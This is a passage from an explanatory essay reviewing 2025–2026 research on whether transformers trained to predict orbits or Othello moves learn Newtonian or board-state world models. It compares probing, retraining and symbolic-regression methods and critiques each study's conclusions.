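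A few examples never determine the rest of the answers, so the network has to extrapolate, and its extrapolations reveal its inductive bias. Although this method is called a probe, it changes the network, unlike the probes discussed so far, which read from it.

The simplest case in the paper is a walker on a line of five squares. The network learns from sequences of moves (left, right or stay) to predict a possible next move. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take the walker from square 1 to square 2. For each new task, the researchers randomly label every square 0 or 1 and retrain a copy of the network on 100 examples. If the network keeps track of the square, it should give these two sequences the same label in every task, but if it tracks something else, such as the number of moves to the right, it will sometimes label them differently.

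Vafa and colleagues ran the test on five types of network, including LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Network | Line: same state alike | Line: different states apart | Othello: same state alike | Othello: different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
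| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

All the trained networks almost always chose legal moves. On the line task, however, the transformer was only about half as reliable as a perfect learner at giving matching answers to inputs with the same state. In Othello, training to predict moves did not improve either of the transformer's scores, although a similar network, Othello-GPT, has an internal representation of the board that researchers can read and edit.

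This seems to be partly because the networks merge states that allow the same next moves. Squares 2, 3 and 4 of the line all allow every move, and two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling boards apart when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to draw the board, even its wrong boards often had the right set of legal moves.

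The Othello scores are difficult to interpret, however. The researchers also gave the networks ordinary tasks that depend on the board, such as deciding which colour has more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves got this right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not, so its earlier training had taught it something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues report that performance on such tasks correlates with the two probe scores combined, but they don't say whether the correlation is positive or negative. In their tables it is negative for accuracy, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse on the tasks. The probe may measure how networks extrapolate from 100 examples, but in Othello it does not reliably show whether they can use the board.

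### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks in which the answer was a weighted sum of the numbers in the Newtonian state (relative position, relative velocity and the two masses). They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

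The researchers then retrained the network to predict force, using the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points and had it predict the rest. The predicted forces had the wrong directions and magnitudes.

In a larger test, they retrained it to give the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took 1,000 of its answers at random, called this sample a galaxy, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that gives those answers from the two masses and the distance. They did this five times. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance between them. Two of the formulas that the search returned were

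F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂)

and

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's answers, it returned Newton's law all five times.

The five different formulas are good evidence that the retrained network had no accurate law of force. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same retrained network and differed only in which answers the researchers happened to draw. If those answers have little to do with the true force, a search through formulas full of sines and cosines will fit the chance features of each sample and return a new formula every time.

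### Whether the mass was there to find

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass cancels out when calculating its path, and the simulation left out the pull between planets, which could have been used to infer it. The planet's mass otherwise affects only the star's small movement around their common centre of gravity. Even Jupiter, which is about as heavy as any planet in the data, keeps the Sun only 0.005 AU from that centre, or a third of a bin. The strength of the force on most of these planets therefore can't be worked out from the sequences alone, although the star's mass can be worked out from the size and period of an orbit.

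The comparison with the oracle was unequal because the oracle received both masses. It predicted forces without using any law, by averaging the forces from the two training cases whose true states were closest to the one in question. Its success shows that a learner given the right state can pass the test, but not that a learner given only the positions can.

The missing masses do not explain the wrong arrows, because in that test Vafa and colleagues divided all the forces on each planet by the largest of them, which removes the masses from the problem. The correct arrow points at the Sun and has a length proportional to 1/r², where r is the planet's distance from the Sun. The Earth's distance varies by only about 3 per cent, so its arrow hardly changes length. A network with any useful idea of force only had to point the arrow towards the Sun, whose position was in the data.

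As a control in the test of force strength, the researchers added two labelled points from every test orbit to the training examples. Within one orbit only the distance changes, so a single label is enough to work out the rest without knowing any mass. If a planet feels a force of 9 units at 2 AU, it must feel 4 units at 3 AU. But training mixed these labels with those from thousands of other systems and adjusted the weights to fit them all, whereas a physicist would be given the label alongside the orbit. The network therefore had to store a separate constant for each orbit and recognise the orbit later, which it could do badly even if it had learned the inverse-square law.

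As another control, Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the Sun's, so both moved visibly around their common centre of gravity. If one body stays three times as far from that centre as the other, it has a third of the other's mass, which is Mach's definition applied to orbits. The separation and the period then give the total mass. The new network did just as badly on the inductive bias probe, even when the researchers gave it two answers from each orbit and tested it only on the rest of that orbit. Symbolic regression on its forces gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which includes one of the masses and weakens with distance, but far too fast.

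This control shows that an invisible planet mass was not the only obstacle. The evidence is weaker for the sequences with weekly positions, because such light bodies move very slowly. Two bodies 20 AU apart, with a total mass of a hundredth of the Sun's, deviate from straight paths by only about three bins in the nearly ten years that a weekly sequence covers. This makes their total mass hard to find, although their mass ratio is still easy to find. The sequences with positions every six months cover about 250 years and do not have this problem.

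Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a star, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor. This task did not require a mass either. In the published example, multiplying each of the two visible values by the square of the planet's distance from the star gives 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by the square of any other distance gives the missing value. The test used only five solar systems, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

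### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to the 7,000 bins. The transformer treats each bin as a separate word, represented by a list of 768 numbers that start at random, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together, such as 3,500 and 3,501.

Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They looked for the weighted sum of each bin's 768 numbers that best matched its true position, and the best match had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be no match. When they drew a circular orbit using these learned positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The learned positions showed roughly which quarter of the circle a planet was in, but they were badly distorted within each quarter, and an inverse-square law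 requires accurate distances.

In small experiments with a point swinging back and forth, they measured how this map improves. With D items of training data and V bins, the shortfall from a perfect map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, however, extra data helped less and less. Using fewer bins helped much more than adding data, but it made the predictions coarser.

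The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that the cause was accumulating error. When the network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes the input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network using coordinates predicted better than the one using bins, whatever the amount of training data.

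They then varied how many past positions the network could see and trained probes to read two sets of quantities from its activity. One set described the whole ellipse: its long and short half-axes, and a vector that points along the long axis and whose length measures how stretched the orbit is. The other set was the force and its components.

| Past positions visible | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
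|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network with the long memory seems to fit an ellipse to all the points it has been given and continue along it, while the one with the short memory calculates a force. The long-memory network predicted better, probably because a fit to 100 points averages out errors. Training to predict thus favoured Kepler's description over Newton's, which is a problem for Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding what produced the data.

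Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's second law links three successive moments. If r is the planet's position and Δt the time between observations, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line, and the last term bends the path. A network that sees only r(t) and r(t − Δt) therefore has to work out the acceleration to predict the next position accurately. The formula holds for any law of force, so finding the acceleration inside such a network confirms that it predicts by local steps, but not that it has a general law of gravity.

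The experiment also could not test whether the network had learned about mass. Every simulated planet circled a star with GM equal to 1, so the network could store the star's pull as a fixed part of its weights. For a planet of unit mass, force and acceleration were also the same. The restriction to two positions would have kept the network from detecting differences in the star's mass, because two positions give only the planet's place and velocity, which can be the same around a light star and a heavy one. The network would need a third position to tell them apart. The restriction led the network to represent forces in this experiment because the star's mass never varied.

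Liu, the first author, defends the network with the long memory in a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* He points out that people catch balls without solving Newton's equations, probably by extending a curve. He argues that several world models can fit equally well when the only task is to predict the motion of planets, and that more varied tasks would favour Newton's, because ellipses don't fit chaotic motion. He also advises against strict limits on memory in practical systems, since a video generator needs a record of what was in a room.

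The two descriptions differ most clearly when something disturbs the planet. If a passing body pushes it, the network with the short memory needs two new positions before it can follow the new orbit, while the one with the long memory is still fitting many points from the old ellipse. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes a similar point about the original transformer, which "could never send a rocket to the moon" without a general law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would handle unfamiliar situations far better, but they did not test this with a push.

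### Whether retraining destroys the physics it looks for

Liu and colleagues wrote that without the right inductive biases "it is impossible to learn" the correct model. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, doubt that the original transformer failed to learn the correct model. They argue that Vafa and colleagues damaged the network's knowledge of physics by retraining the network to test for that knowledge.

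Researchers trained a copy of the 109-million-weight transformer on orbits, then kept its weights fixed. A probe estimated the force from a weighted sum of the numbers in the tenth of the transformer's twelve layers. The researchers tested this method on 50 sets of orbits with settings outside the training range and compared it with several alternatives.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
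|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum of the unchanged network's activity | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The unchanged network therefore contained much more information about force than a weighted sum of the positions could provide. After full retraining, almost none of that information was usable. For Jupiter, the retrained network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

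Internò and colleagues also examined how retraining had damaged the network. The later layers had changed most. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with a planet's speed and distance had dropped by about 0.15, while those with mass had stayed the same. The researchers blame the narrow range of retraining examples. The original training covered stars of many masses, but every retraining example came from our solar system, where the star's mass is always the same, so a network could reduce its errors there by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

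This plausibly explains the wrong arrows, but it does not fit the test that produced the five formulas, in which Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The comparison in the table is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 10,000 varied orbits and the network was retrained on a much narrower set. A better control would retrain the whole network on the same orbits as the probe. In two of three experiments on simulated gas and stars, full retraining did only slightly worse than a probe on the unchanged network, so retraining does not always destroy what a network has already learned.

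In the remaining case, a simulated supernova, retraining had the opposite fault. The network predicted the explosion badly, and the probe found almost no trace of the energy in the network, with a correlation of about 0.2. After full retraining, the correlation was 0.71. The network had learned something new during retraining, so a good score after retraining is also unreliable evidence of what it had learned earlier.

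Other work suggests retraining usually does some harm, though often less than in the orbit experiment. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a probe could read the total charge in a particle detector with an R² of 0.997 before retraining and 0.960 afterwards. *Frozen in Time* (2026) describes a network for simulating many kinds of physics that became much worse at simulating some of them after engineers adapted it to laboratory measurements of a flowing fluid.

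Internò and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that they recovered the law of gravity. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a term made of sines, which they call residual noise. At 10 AU, the inverse-square part is only 0.001, so the sine term may well matter more. In a simpler formula on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gravity increases with distance. The part of the best formula that they print includes neither mass. For Venus, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

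Their result also conflicts with the importance that Liu and colleagues gave to the distorted map, because a network trained on the same kind of data still contained a fair approximation to the force. Liu and colleagues had looked only at how the network represents each bin on input, and later layers could have corrected some of the distortion. The approximation is also less surprising because a network that predicts the next position from earlier ones has, in effect, computed how the path bends, and for a planet of given mass the bend is proportional to the force.

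### Having the law and using it

The three groups disagree partly because they use different standards. Internò and colleagues say a network has learned the physics if a simple probe can read it. Liu and colleagues also use a probe but require a nearly perfect reading. Vafa and colleagues require the network to rely on the physics when it learns something new from a few examples. A student who can recite Newton's law but never thinks to use it on an unfamiliar problem would meet the first standard but not the last.

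As with the latent thoughts, finding information inside a network is, on its own, weak evidence that the network uses it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) gives the same warning about networks that plan by simulating future states. None of the three groups changed an orbit network's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted path changed.

Liu and colleagues call the network that fits ellipses a curve-fitter, but *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, takes a narrower view of curve-fitting. It compares two imaginary machines that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth line through Tycho Brahe's recorded angles. The other works out where the Earth and Mars are on their orbits and calculates the angle from that, so it treats what the astronomer sees as the consequence of an arrangement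 in space. The second machine uses hidden variables, but they do not include mass. By that comparison, a network that encodes the axes of an ellipse has gone beyond the regularities in its data, as Kepler did, without reaching a cause.

Later experiments support Vafa and colleagues on one point and Liu and colleagues on another. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 pairs of bodies with comparable masses, using the same 7,000 bins. They then retrained each network with 25 labelled forces per orbit, far more than in the original force test. They scored each predicted force by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain transformer averaged only 0.337, so a lack of labels was not the main problem.

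Another version of the network recorded each planet's position relative to its star, and a training penalty made its internal record of a body change consistently from one moment to the next. It received no forces or masses before the retraining, and it scored 0.544. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without retraining again, the plain network scored 0.271 and the modified one scored 0.413. Both networks went through the same retraining, so damage from retraining cannot easily explain the difference. But these figures come from a single training run, and the direction of gravity does not depend on mass. Christou and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether the strength of the force in their networks changes correctly with mass.

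They also found again that a model can forecast more accurately without following the physics more closely. The version that forecast positions most accurately had a built-in rule for combining the bodies' relative positions and motions, but it conserved angular momentum less well than a simpler version. Angular momentum stays constant in every real orbit of this kind.

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, avoided both probes and retraining by choosing a world in which the hidden law varies. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black, so a table of 18 entries specifies the whole law, and 262,144 such tables are possible. Guo and Liu trained networks on half of them, then showed each network eight frames from a world with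 a law not used in training and had it predict the next eight. A network passed only if it predicted all 512 cells correctly.

A standard image network predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly but completed only 18.9 per cent of the sequences without a mistake. A small transformer completed 25.8 per cent. When the researchers attached to each cell a record of its neighbourhood in the previous frame, the same transformer completed 99.9 per cent. The change put each situation next to its result without revealing the law, so the network could look up what had happened before in the same circumstances.

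This is a clear case of a network that learns by prediction, works out an unseen law from observations and applies it correctly. The task is much easier than inferring gravity in some ways, because there is no noise and the frames contain every table entry the network will need. But unlike the orbit experiment of Liu and colleagues, it has a hidden quantity that differs between worlds and that the network must identify to make its predictions.

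Researchers could run a similar test for mass by training a network on orbits around stars of many masses, then giving it the first few positions of a planet around a star heavier than any in its training. They could also look for the numbers inside the network that represent the star's mass and change them, as researchers did with the colour of a disc inside Othello-GPT. If the network uses those numbers as a mass, quadrupling the mass they represent should halve the time a planet takes to complete an orbit of the same size.
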